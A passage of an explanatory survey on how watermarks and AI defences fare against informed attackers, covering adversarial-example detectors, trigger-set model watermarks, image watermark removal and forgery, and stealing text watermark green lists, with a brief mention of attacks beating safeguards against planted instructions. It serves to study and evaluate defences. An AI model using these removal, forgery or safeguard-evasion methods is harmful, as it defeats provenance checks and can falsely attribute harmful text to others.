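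A secret key cannot prevent removal on its own, because rewriting the whole text removes the mark however long the key is. When the lists depended on the previous token, an attacker without the key had to change about 60 tokens, instead of a dozen with it. Keeping the key secret protects that watermark only if 60 changes would damage the text too much for it to be useful.

Partial knowledge is also more useful against a watermark than against a cipher. Decrypting a good cipher with even one wrong bit in the key produces gibberish. But suppose an attacker has studied a watermark's fixed green list and guesses each word's colour correctly 80% of the time. When the attacker picks a word in the text that they think is green, they are right about 90% of the time, and when they replace it with a word they think is red, the new word is actually green only 20% of the time. Each swap therefore removes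 about 0.7 green words on average, and the attacker needs about 34 swaps, only ten more than someone who knows the whole list.

Forgery is much more like breaking a cipher. To get a new text flagged, the forger needs far more green tokens than chance would give, which is very hard without the key. At a threshold of z = 6, the detector would flag only about one in a billion texts written without the key, and the forger couldn't tell which ones without access to the detector. Marked passages measured by Kirchenbauer and colleagues had an average z-score of about 8.4. A secret key can therefore stop people from forging entirely new text, as long as marked output does not reveal the green lists, but it does not stop them from inserting a sentence into a genuine marked text.

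Kerckhoffs's principle allows everything except the key to become public, but in most watermarking schemes the detector needs the key, so a detector that anyone can run on their own computer contains the key. The DVD industry had this problem with its players. Petitcolas concluded that letting the public check for a mark requires either tamper-resistant devices or a central service that does the checking. A central service keeps the key from attackers, but they can still query it. According to *Digital Watermarking Security*, attackers who can repeatedly submit slightly altered copies to a detector can be quite effective without knowing how the watermark works.

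## What happened when other AI defences were tested by attackers who knew them?

Researchers tested other AI defences against informed attackers for years before providers began marking AI-generated text. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An *adversarial example* is a picture with barely visible changes that fool a classifier. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers label such pictures correctly, with little success, and several groups had started building detectors to reject them instead.

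### Ten detectors for altered pictures

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector. The second knew everything about it, including its *parameters*, the numbers it had learned in training. The third knew its design and training method but not its parameters, and had to practise on a copy they had trained themselves. This third attacker resembles the informed attacker in watermarking, who knows the scheme but not the key.

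Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors with a stronger general-purpose attack than the quick ones several papers had relied on. This was enough to make six of them do much worse than their designers believed, even though the attack did not take the detectors into account. Against an attacker who knew the detector and its parameters, five gave no protection, three were slightly better than an undefended classifier, and two helped only on simple images.

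Metzen and colleagues, for example, built a detector that reads the signals inside the classifier instead of the picture. It caught 99% of the pictures altered with two older attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack. When they used it without trying to fool the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures and also rejected 28% of ordinary ones. When they aimed the attack at the detector too, the detector failed completely. This required changes 34% larger, but people still could not see them.

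Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier to put altered handwritten digits in a category of their own. It recognised 98.5% of the digits altered by an attacker who ignored the defence, but an attacker who targeted the defence succeeded every time. Hiding the classifier's parameters hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner then split the training pictures in half, trained a copy of the defence on each half, and attacked one copy using only the other. They succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed against undefended classifiers.

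This last result does not carry over directly to watermarks. Classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so practising on one helps an attacker fool another. But different watermark keys give unrelated green lists, so an attacker who practises with a *surrogate key*, generated for a private copy of the scheme, learns nothing about which words are green in the provider's text. The attacker may still learn a way of rewriting text that works whichever key the provider chose.

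Some detectors relied on a side effect of the attacks their designers had tried. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that altered images of digits differed from normal ones in features that hardly vary among normal images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank margins around the digits, where the attacks had left faint marks. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such margins. An attacker who knows this can leave the margins alone, much as someone who knows about a watermark's template can delete its peaks.

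### Why the designers' own tests failed

Designers soon claimed that their defences could resist attackers who knew everything about them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The usual attack repeatedly alters a picture using the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding the pixel values or adding random changes before classification. The standard attack then failed, although altered pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradient, or averaged it over many random draws, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. They could not refute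 the claims made for one of the remaining two, adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels.

By 2020 many designers were testing their own defences with attacks adapted to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, most of which had already been tested this way. The designers had often made small changes to a standard attack and stopped when it failed. Some gave the attack a separate goal for each part of the defence, which made it so complicated that it achieved none of them. Others attacked one component and left out another that mattered. No single method worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues had to study how each defence worked before attacking it.

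Carlini and Wagner had run into the same difficulty in 2017. Feinman and colleagues' detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the picture if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first used an attack that had worked against other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the altered pictures. A designer could have published that figure as evidence that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner looked for the reason and found that the measure of disagreement gave the attack no steady signal to follow. They then rewrote the attack to fool many randomised copies of the classifier at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

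Even so, this was the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken. On colour photographs, it forced an attacker to make changes five times larger, though people still could not see them. A test that reports only success or failure would not show that a defence had made an attack harder without stopping it.

### Marks that prove who owns a model

Developers also watermark models themselves so that they can recognise stolen copies. In one common design, the owner trains a classifier to give labels chosen in advance to a set of *key images*, such as "airplane" for certain abstract pictures. These images and their labels, called the *trigger set*, serve as the watermark key. If the owner suspects that a rival's service runs on a stolen copy, they send it the key images and count how often it gives the chosen labels. The thief has the whole model and can retrain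 it, but needs it to stay accurate, so accuracy replaces the quality constraint.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, collected eleven of these schemes and six existing attacks. Ten of the eleven had originally been tested against three or fewer of the attacks, and one had been tested against none. Lee and colleagues also designed attacks for a thief who knows how the owner makes key images but has neither the images nor the training data. The thief trains small networks to produce imitation key images that the stolen model responds to as it does to the real ones, then retrains the model to label the imitations at random. If the imitations are good enough, the model stops recognising the real key images too.

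They marked 55 models, one for each scheme on each of five image collections. For attacks that alter the model, they counted the mark as removed if the model gave the owner's label to fewer than 80% of the key images and lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. Every scheme failed against at least two existing attacks and at least two tailored ones, though not on every collection.

Knowing the scheme did not always help, as these results for retraining show:

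| Key images the owner used | Picture collection | Still recognised after ordinary retraining | Still recognised after tailored retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures with added noise | Small colour photographs | 99% | 4% |
| Pictures unrelated to the model's task | Small colour photographs | 99% | 17% |
| Normal pictures with an added pattern | Road signs | 0.4% | 54% |

The tailored attack did worse than the ordinary one on the road signs because the networks imitated that scheme's key images badly. An attacker who has both methods would use the ordinary one there. Watermarks also held up better on the two datasets with the most categories, where the attacks often reduced the model's accuracy too much.

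Five or six of the schemes (the paper gives both figures) failed against kinds of attack that their designers had already tested. One designer had reported that a thief could not pick out the key images among ordinary queries and answer them at random. Lee and colleagues tried a better way of detecting the key images, and it worked.

The 80% threshold favours the thief, however. In one test of the scheme with abstract pictures, the model still gave the owner's label to 24% of the key images, and Lee and colleagues counted the mark as removed. If the owner has 100 key images, an unrelated model with ten categories would match about 10 of the owner's labels by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The 24 matches are therefore 4.7 standard deviations above chance, which is stronger evidence than the z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues required to detect a watermark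 in a text. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, ordinary retraining removed the mark from 19 of the 55 models instead of 36.

In *SoK*, presented at a security conference in 2022, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) set thresholds to limit false accusations. They trained 20 to 30 unmarked models on each of two picture collections and set each scheme's threshold at a level an unmarked model would exceed about 5% of the time. For the scheme with abstract pictures, the threshold on the small colour photographs was 15%, so a model that recognised 24% of the key images would still count as marked.

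Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes under the stricter definition of removal, and none withstood the attacks. All eleven had published claims of robustness, three of them against any removal attack, and several had also been in Lee and colleagues' study. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had chosen but not its settings, and the owner could choose the settings that did best against the attacker's best reply. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing the mark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by at most three percentage points.

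A thief who knew the scheme could sometimes remove a mark that general attacks of the same kind left in place. Uchida and colleagues' scheme stores its message in the average of a layer's filters, which are small grids of numbers inside the model. Lukas and colleagues removed the mark by moving every filter slightly away from that average and retraining the model to recover its accuracy. No other modification of the model removed it, though training a new model on the stolen model's answers did. DAWN gives wrong labels to a small share of queries, and the owner later checks a suspected copy for those errors. The attackers sent several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averaged the answers, which mostly cancelled the errors. Without the averaging, training a copy on the answers removed this mark on ImageNet but not on the small colour photographs.

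Lukas and colleagues showed that a thief could remove all eleven marks without knowing which scheme the owner had used. They made the stolen model's answers less confident, then used them to train a model that had already been trained on other pictures (a technique called *transfer learning*). Neither technique was new, and no single attack had removed every mark on ImageNet, but the combination did. The original tests therefore failed partly because they included too few attacks, and a longer fixed set could have corrected that.

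This attack takes little computing but a lot of data. On ImageNet, transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. The thief needed at least 500,000 unlabelled pictures of the right kind. Owners of models trained on pictures that are hard to collect, such as medical scans, would be better protected than these experiments suggest.

### A mark whose designers tested it against informed attackers

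One of the eleven schemes had been tested unusually carefully. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) noticed that a network processes the key images in an ordinary trigger set mostly with parts it does not use for normal pictures. A thief who trains a copy on normal pictures and the original's answers therefore gets a good model without the mark. Jia and colleagues trained the network to process key images and normal pictures in the same way, so that a copy would pick up the mark too. After this kind of theft, the copy gave the owner's label to 38% of the key images on average, compared with 6% for an ordinary trigger set. They calculated that fewer than 100 queries would be enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence.

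Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their scheme's parameters can defeat it. An attacker who knows the *trigger*, a pattern added to the key images, can refuse to answer queries with any picture that contains it, or train the mark away. Jia and colleagues compare these parameters to cryptographic keys, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, but a key has to be hard to guess.

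In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, the thief knew everything except which category the key images came from and which label the owner had given them. On pictures of clothing, recognition of the key images fell from 49% to 23% when the thief guessed the two categories wrongly, and to 6% when the guess was right. With ten categories there are only 90 possible pairs, or about 6.5 bits of secrecy. Jia and colleagues reply that training a model for every pair would cost more than the theft saved. A thief who had the trigger could probably find the pair with less computation, by adding the trigger to a picture from each category and seeing which answer changed. A thief who also lacked the trigger would have much more to guess.

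Jia and colleagues also reported that the mark survived transfer learning, whereas Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning removed it, but the two groups used the name for different attacks. Jia and colleagues retrained the stolen copy on another country's road signs. Lukas and colleagues started with a model that had never carried the mark and trained it on answers from the owner's model. The scheme still did better than its rivals on ImageNet, where removing it lowered the accuracy of the thief's model more than removing any rival mark did.

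### Do these studies exaggerate?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published safeguards meant to keep language models from following harmful or planted instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the safeguards, though the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of them.

Results like this probably overstate how often defences fail, because researchers choose what to attack and a paper about a failed attack is harder to publish. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences as instructive examples, so the fact that all thirteen failed doesn't give a failure rate for the field. Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence because they studied all nine defences at one conference that claimed to resist a fully informed attacker without offering a mathematical proof. Seven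 of the nine failed at least partly. A developer whose only evidence is an attack set chosen without regard to the defence should expect similar odds of failure until someone has seriously tried to break the defence.

### A fixed set of attacks that worked

Fixed attack sets have a better record in tests of image classifiers. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that testers can run on a classifier without adjusting anything. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one got fewer altered pictures right than their designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers.

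The threat model helped because it is narrow and exact. In the most common version, the attacker knows the whole classifier and may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds if the classifier puts the changed picture in the wrong category. A program can check both conditions, so designers and attackers cannot dispute whether an attack counts.

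AutoAttack also adapts to each classifier, although it always uses the same four attacks. Three of them use the classifier's gradient to compute a new change for each picture. The fourth does not use gradients, so it can expose a classifier that seems robust only because it hides them. A watermark benchmark, by contrast, applies the same blurring and compression to every scheme.

Watermark testers cannot simply copy this approach. A program can check exactly whether each pixel value in an image changed by at most 8 out of 255, but there is no equally exact check that a rewritten essay keeps its meaning. An informed attacker also cannot compute the gradient of a detector without its secret key, and has to guide the attack some other way.

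Even for classifiers, AutoAttack is reliable only for certain designs. *RobustBench* normally excludes defences that make random choices, leave no useful gradient, or run an optimisation for each picture, because standard attacks can make them look more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce et al., 2022) tested defences of the last kind with attacks designed for each one, and found that none significantly improved on ordinary robust classifiers. A good score also applies only to the changes that the threat model allows, so a classifier that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture.

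The reliable scores showed that progress was slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, about three points above the previous best. The best classifiers label almost all of the unaltered photographs correctly. The paper predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most. It estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the limit of 8 make a picture stop looking like the original object. An attack can therefore satisfy an exact quality constraint and count as successful even though it has spoiled the picture.

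## How well do image watermarks hold up against attacks designed for them?

Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to attack image watermarks without using the real detector's gradient, and none needs much computing power.

### Practising on a private copy

Anyone who knows how a watermark works can generate a surrogate key, mark their own images with it, and search for an edit that makes the mark unreadable. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on five schemes for watermarking images made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The attacker knows the watermarking method but not the provider's key or hidden message, and has an older, weaker version of the generator.

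They wrote the attacker's goal as a formula. If x is a marked picture, A(x) the edited copy and k a surrogate key, the attacker looks for the edit that maximises

the average over k of p(A(x), k) + Q(A(x), x)

Here p is the detector's p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the key at least as well by chance. A high p-value means the detector doesn't detect a watermark. Q measures how similar the two pictures look. The average is over many keys because the attacker doesn't know which one the provider drew.

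Finding the best edit with gradients requires a detector whose output changes smoothly with the image. Three of the schemes already had one. For the other two, Lukas and colleagues trained a neural network to read marks made with the surrogate key and used its gradient instead. One surrogate key was enough. The work took less than an hour on one GPU and needed no contact with the provider.

They tried two kinds of edit. One adds faint noise computed for each picture. The other passes the picture through an *autoencoder*, a network that squeezes a picture into a compact code and rebuilds it, after training the network to lose the mark on the way. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the best edit for each scheme gave these results:

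| Scheme | Best edit | Pictures still detected | Visual difference (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Noise | 5.2% | 0.032 |
| WDM | Autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.056 |
| DWT | Autoencoder | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Autoencoder | 6.3% | 0.073 |

The last three were the default choices in the published code for Stable Diffusion. Lukas and colleagues set no limit on visual difference in advance. For each scheme, they chose the edit that changed the picture least among those that left fewer than 10% of pictures detected. The noise that defeated Tree-Ring altered each colour value by at most 2 out of 255, a quarter of what the usual test for image classifiers allows.

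They also ran the kind of test that Wen and colleagues had used to support their claim that Tree-Ring was robust. Blurring, JPEG compression, cropping, noise, jitter, quantisation and rotation could not remove any of the five marks without spoiling the picture. A developer who tested only these attacks would have called all five schemes robust. The autoencoder gives the clearest evidence of what tailoring adds. It removed only the DWT mark without the special training, but removed all five in a single pass after it.

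The attack worked because these schemes, unlike the green lists, hide the mark in much the same way whatever the key. Lukas and colleagues call it a design flaw that one private key was enough to defeat a watermark made with another. RivaGAN and WDM resisted the noise attack even at 10 out of 255. The researchers suspect this is because the keys in those two schemes vary more.

Two shortcuts limit what the study shows. First, Lukas and colleagues added WDM's mark to finished images, because retraining the generator to build the mark in, as WDM's designers do, would have taken 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time. Second, the attacker's generator was an earlier version of the provider's own. A private generator would be harder to imitate, although this probably matters most for Tree-Ring, the only one of the five marks added during generation in these tests.

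### Averaging away the picture

Some schemes add almost the same pattern, d, to every picture. If an attacker averages many marked pictures, their contents blur together but d remains. Subtracting the average of many unmarked pictures then leaves an estimate of d, which the attacker can subtract from a marked picture to remove the mark or add to an unmarked one to forge it. The leftover content shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so averaging 5,000 instead of 50 reduces it by a factor of about ten. The Geneva researchers used a similar method in 1999, when they averaged blocks of one picture to find its template.

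*Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tests an averaging attack on twelve watermarking schemes. The attacker needs a collection of images that carry the same watermark, but doesn't need to know which scheme made it. In a version that is easier for the attacker, they also have the unmarked originals. The attacked image had to look the same as before, but the paper set no numerical limit on how much it could change.

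Five schemes did badly. RAWatermark's detector could barely distinguish attacked pictures from unmarked ones. The share of hidden bits recovered correctly from attacked pictures was 57% for DwtDctSvd, 56% for Gaussian Shading and 24% for RoSteALS, where guessing gives 50%. Yang and colleagues found that averaging 5,000 pictures reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate from 100% to 14%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging also exposed concentric rings in pictures marked with RingID, a later scheme built on the same idea as Tree-Ring.

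Tree-Ring's designers presented it as robust, and it is robust to crude damage. In tests reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), the detector still found the mark after blurring that made a cat's eyes disappear, and after an eightfold increase in brightness. Averaging defeated the watermark with far less harm to the picture.

Forging Tree-Ring marks was even easier. The detector accepted the forged marks at every number of averaged pictures from 5 to 5,000. With 500 or more, the scores of forged and genuine pictures were too similar for any threshold to separate them. Anyone with a few hundred pictures from a service that uses one Tree-Ring key could make a real photograph look AI-generated to the detector.

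The attack did not require knowing the watermarking method, but knowing it improved the results. Yang and colleagues ran the generation steps backwards on their collected images, as Tree-Ring's detector does, and then averaged the results. This gave them rings nearly identical to the provider's key.

The remaining six schemes, Stable Signature, WmAdapter, RivaGAN, SSL, HiDDeN and DwtDct, held up. Most of them adjust the mark to each picture's content, so averaging reveals little common pattern, and their detectors still scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues recommend this approach. For schemes that can't use it, they suggest using several keys, which gives only partial protection. When the attacker's collection mixed pictures with three different Tree-Ring keys, the detector's score after the attack rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7.

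### A mark with no key

*Watermark Anything*, a system from Meta's researchers, hides a 32-bit message in a picture and can mark separate regions of it. It has no secret key, and the programs that add and read the mark are both public. Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues examined how this affects its security in *Neural Watermarking*.

They first used the public programs to study the mark and found a repeating pattern, with 99.6% of its variation in a single mixture of red, green and blue. Converting pictures to greyscale cut detection from 100% to zero on 1,000 photographs. To keep the colours, they erased the pattern's frequencies from that one mixture instead. The detector still flagged 25% of the pictures, and the average similarity between marked and attacked copies was above 35 decibels (35 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 levels out of 255).

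In the next test, the attacker had only one marked picture and no access to the programs. The attacker estimated the pattern by separating the picture's fine grain from its content, then used the estimate to remove the mark from other pictures with the same message. The detector flagged 20% of these, at about the same quality. The attacker could also copy the mark onto clean photographs, and the detector accepted all of them. The forged marks were less visible than those added by Watermark Anything itself, changing the pictures by about 1.3 levels compared with 3.6.

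These results assume that all the pictures carry the same message, as they would if the message identified a user or a company. Tarhini and colleagues used the system's own rule, which flags a picture when at least 7% of its pixels look marked. They did not report a false-positive rate, so their 20% is hard to compare with figures from the other studies.

Tarhini and colleagues blame how designers train these systems. Training rewards marks for surviving damage, which repeating patterns do well, but does not penalise patterns that outsiders can predict. The researchers know of no established way to add security to the training goal. In *WARP*, too, running the same tool again removed most marks that had no key. Butora and Bas, two members of the team, had earlier found a keyless pattern in pictures processed with Adobe's photo software and shown that they could remove it or add it to other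 pictures.

*Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. To survive damage, a watermark's signal has to be stronger or more widely spread, and both make it easier to find. The paper's attacker has one marked picture, doesn't know the scheme and cannot query the detector. The attacker feeds the picture to an ordinary image-recognition network, picks out the few of its internal signals that seem to respond to the mark, and disturbs them while limiting the change to each pixel. Ba and colleagues tested seven schemes, including StegaStamp, RivaGAN and HiDDeN, at several detection thresholds, one of them with a 5% false-positive rate. They report a 60% gain in removal success over earlier attacks and a 51% gain in forgery accuracy.

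An attack's gain over weaker attacks doesn't show what share of the marks survived. The argument is plausible, and the fixed green list had the same trade-off in text, but the size of the leak depends on the attacker. HiDDeN's designers trained it to survive damage, yet when Yang and colleagues averaged images marked with it, the pattern they extracted disappeared.

### A contest with two levels of knowledge

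Knowing the method might add little if the pictures themselves give so much away. A NeurIPS 2024 contest, *Erasing the Invisible*, offers some evidence. It had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures. In one, the teams knew which schemes had marked the pictures but not the settings or the generator. In the other, they knew nothing about the schemes. According to the organisers' *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions.

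The organisers of the NeurIPS 2024 watermark removal challenge used 10,000 unmarked pictures to set detection thresholds with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They combined several measures of visual damage into a penalty added to the score, rather than setting a minimum quality, so that a team could not win by ruining the pictures. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that one team won both tracks.

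| | Schemes known | Schemes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Still detected, first place | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Still detected, second place | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Still detected, third place | 12.7% | 8.7% |
| Quality penalty, first place (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.136 |

The difference between 3.7% and 4.3% is about two pictures out of 300. This doesn't show that knowing the scheme doesn't help, because the tracks used different pictures, and the schemes in one may have been easier to remove than those in the other. Teams could also submit to either track up to five times a day and see their scores, which gave them limited detector access, though the average team made only about nine submissions in all.

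The winners also learned enough about the secret schemes to tailor their attack. They inspected the 300 pictures and their Fourier transforms by hand and sorted the pictures into four groups: those with traces at the border, circles in the spectrum, squares in the spectrum, or no visible trace. They then rebuilt the pictures in each group with a diffusion model, at a strength suited to that group.

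Half the pictures in the other track carried a modified version of StegaStamp, the scheme that did best in *WARP* among marks added to finished pictures. Nils Lukas was on this team too, and its approach resembled his surrogate keys. The team used a public copy of StegaStamp to mark each of its own pictures twice, once with a random message and once with the opposite message, and trained an autoencoder to turn one version into the other. This took less than two hours on one GPU. The attack initially cut detection to 2.3% of the track's pictures but dulled their colours. Repairing the pictures raised detection to 3.7%.

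The other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring. The team removed that mark without any training by shifting each picture a few pixels sideways and restoring the edge. The rings protect the mark against rotation, but a sideways shift changes the phase of the waves that make up the picture, meaning where their crests fall, and the detector is sensitive to phase. Anyone who understood the detector could have predicted this weakness, though a fixed attack set that included small shifts would also have exposed it.

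### When the attacker has the detector

In *LiBRA*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume a much stronger attacker, who can run the detector and compute its gradient, and who knows the watermark key or has a good estimate of it. The key is the provider's string of bits, which the detector compares with the string it reads from a picture.

Earlier attacks of this kind pushed every bit towards the wrong value, which a careful provider can detect. Stable Signature, for instance, hides 48 bits. An unmarked picture matches about 24 of them by chance, so matching far fewer is as suspicious as matching far more. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, a two-sided test flags any picture with fewer than 15 or more than 33 matches. Ye and colleagues therefore steered the bits towards chance agreement, and measured the results with this test on 5,000 pictures for each of four schemes.

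The detector still flagged 3% of the pictures marked with Stable Signature, 4% of those marked with HiDDeN, 5% with MBRS and none with YU1. When the attack pushed every bit towards the wrong value instead, the detector flagged all of them. Ye and colleagues set no fixed quality limit either, but the attacked copies scored between 0.970 and 0.982 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The detector flagged every Stable Signature picture after ordinary edits such as JPEG compression, blurring and cropping.

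The two-sided test also casts doubt on one of the averaging results. After the attack, only 24% of the bits decoded from RoSteALS images were correct. If the message has 100 bits, that is about five standard deviations below chance, so a provider who tested for accuracy both above and below chance would probably still detect most of the images.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a scheme to stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. LiBRA assumes the attacker also has the key, so a watermark can fail against it without violating the principle, just as a cipher can be secure even though someone with the key can read the messages.

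But Ye and colleagues also ran the attack with a random string in place of the true key, and detection rose only from 3% to 4%. The attacker needs the detector's gradient much more than the key. In a neural watermark, the provider could keep the detector's learned parameters secret, and these would then serve as the key. A provider who uses a published detector and keeps only the 48 bits secret has almost no protection, since under a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle we must assume the attacker has that detector.

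LiBRA's result applies directly to an insider, or to a provider that gives its detector to the public. It also shows that a marked picture needs only a small change to escape detection, so an attacker who had a leaked detector or a close imitation of it could remove the mark without spoiling the picture. A scheme that withstood LiBRA would very likely withstand weaker attackers, but one that fails might still be safe from someone who has only the documentation.

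Ye and colleagues also used their attack to test an improved detector. Besides counting matches, this detector checks whether its confidence in each bit varies as much as it does for unmarked pictures. It caught 64% of LiBRA's pictures. When they added a term to the attack to imitate the normal variation, detection fell to 9%, with almost no further loss of quality.

### Schemes that came through some of these attacks

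Stable Signature has a good record against attackers without the detector. It withstood averaging, and Ye and colleagues tested three other attacks that need no detector. Rebuilding the picture with an autoencoder left 41% of marks detectable, UnMarker, which disrupts a picture's frequencies, left 13%, and rebuilding with a diffusion model left 9%. But these attacks reduced the similarity score to between 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.97 for LiBRA. An attacker without the detector can remove most of these marks only by damaging the picture, and a strict quality constraint might rule out all three attacks. None of the three trained on a surrogate key, so it is still uncertain how well the scheme resists an informed attacker.

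Gaussian Shading was among the best at surviving regeneration in *WARP*. Yang and colleagues scrambled its message by averaging, but its pattern is so strong that subtracting it visibly damaged the images in every version of the test, so a quality constraint would probably rule out the attack. None of these studies built an attack specifically for Gaussian Shading. Tree-Ring had also withstood regeneration before researchers defeated it with surrogate keys, averaging and a sideways shift.

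## How well do text watermarks hold up against attacks designed for them?

Attackers have defeated several image watermarks by practising on a private copy, but a private copy cannot show them which words a provider's green lists favour. They can instead learn the lists from text the provider has marked, or find a way of rewriting that works against any lists, and researchers have tried both.

### Learning the green lists from marked text

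*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) tests an attacker who knows the whole scheme except the key and has a small language model of their own. The attacker can request watermarked text from the provider's model. In the main tests, they cannot query the detector or see unwatermarked text from that model.

The attack compares how often each word follows a given context in the provider's text and in text from the attacker's own model. A word that is much more common in the provider's text is probably green in that context. The attacker turns these comparisons into a score for each word. They can then forge the watermark by making their own model favour high-scoring words, or remove it by making a paraphrasing model avoid them.

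Learning a watermark's colours by counting tokens gets harder as the context gets longer. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion sequences of three tokens, and an attacker will see very few of them more than once. SelfHash, a later version of the green-list scheme that its designers recommended for text quality and robustness, looks at the last three tokens and the candidate for the next one. The candidate's colour depends only on the candidate itself and whichever of these tokens has the smallest hash value. Editing one of the other tokens usually doesn't change the colour, so the mark is harder to remove. But the attacker can now learn many colours from counts for a single preceding token, which are much easier to collect. When Jovanović and colleagues left out the counts for shorter contexts, the success rate of their forgeries fell from around 80% to below 50%.

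The attackers collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and the results levelled off at about 10,000 answers. The full set contains at most 24 million tokens. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would need 48 million to be 99% sure of a word's colour after one fairly common word. A forger doesn't need that much certainty, because the detector combines evidence from hundreds of tokens and the forger only has to be right more often than chance.

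The detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A forged text counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10, and a removal only if the text scored at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of shared meaning with the original. Forged texts were about 450 tokens long and paraphrased texts about 900. The ranges below cover two sizes of the provider's model and two sets of prompts.

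| What the green list depends on | Forgeries accepted | Marks removed by ordinary paraphrasing | Marks removed using the learned lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list, called Unigram) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| The previous token | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| One of the last few tokens (SelfHash) | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| All of the last three tokens | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

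The paraphraser in the table is DIPPER, a model trained to reword text. Running DIPPER five times in a row removed only 12–32% of SelfHash's marks, and paraphrasing with ChatGPT removed 16–20%. A developer who tested SelfHash on long texts with these tools would have found it robust. The learned lists raised DIPPER's success rate from almost zero to about 80%.

Forgery worked just as well on harmful requests. One of the provider's models refused every request in a strongly harmful set, while the attacker's model, Mistral-7B, refused 4%. The attacker learned the lists from harmless answers and used them to write harmful texts, 87% of which the detector attributed to the provider's model.

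Designers had assumed that a longer context makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove, and the last row of the table is consistent with this. Jovanović and colleagues object that a scheme with lists that are easy to learn does not gain resistance to removal, because someone who knows the lists can use them to remove the watermark as well as forge it.

Their attack combined the counts for different contexts with the same weights at every position. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) replaces these with a method that chooses which counts to rely on as it goes. The success rates in the table are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same marked text could achieve.

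### Training a paraphraser to beat any key

An attacker who never sees the provider's watermarked text can still practise on text they watermark themselves with surrogate keys. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) gave their attacker the published method but not the provider's key, access to the detector or samples of the provider's output. Lukas had earlier used surrogate keys against image watermarks.

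The attacker watermarks text with their own small model and keys they generate. A paraphraser rewrites each passage several times, and the attacker trains it to prefer rewrites that evade their copy of the detector and preserve the text's quality. Because the keys change throughout training, the paraphraser cannot memorise any green list and has to learn edits that work whatever the key is.

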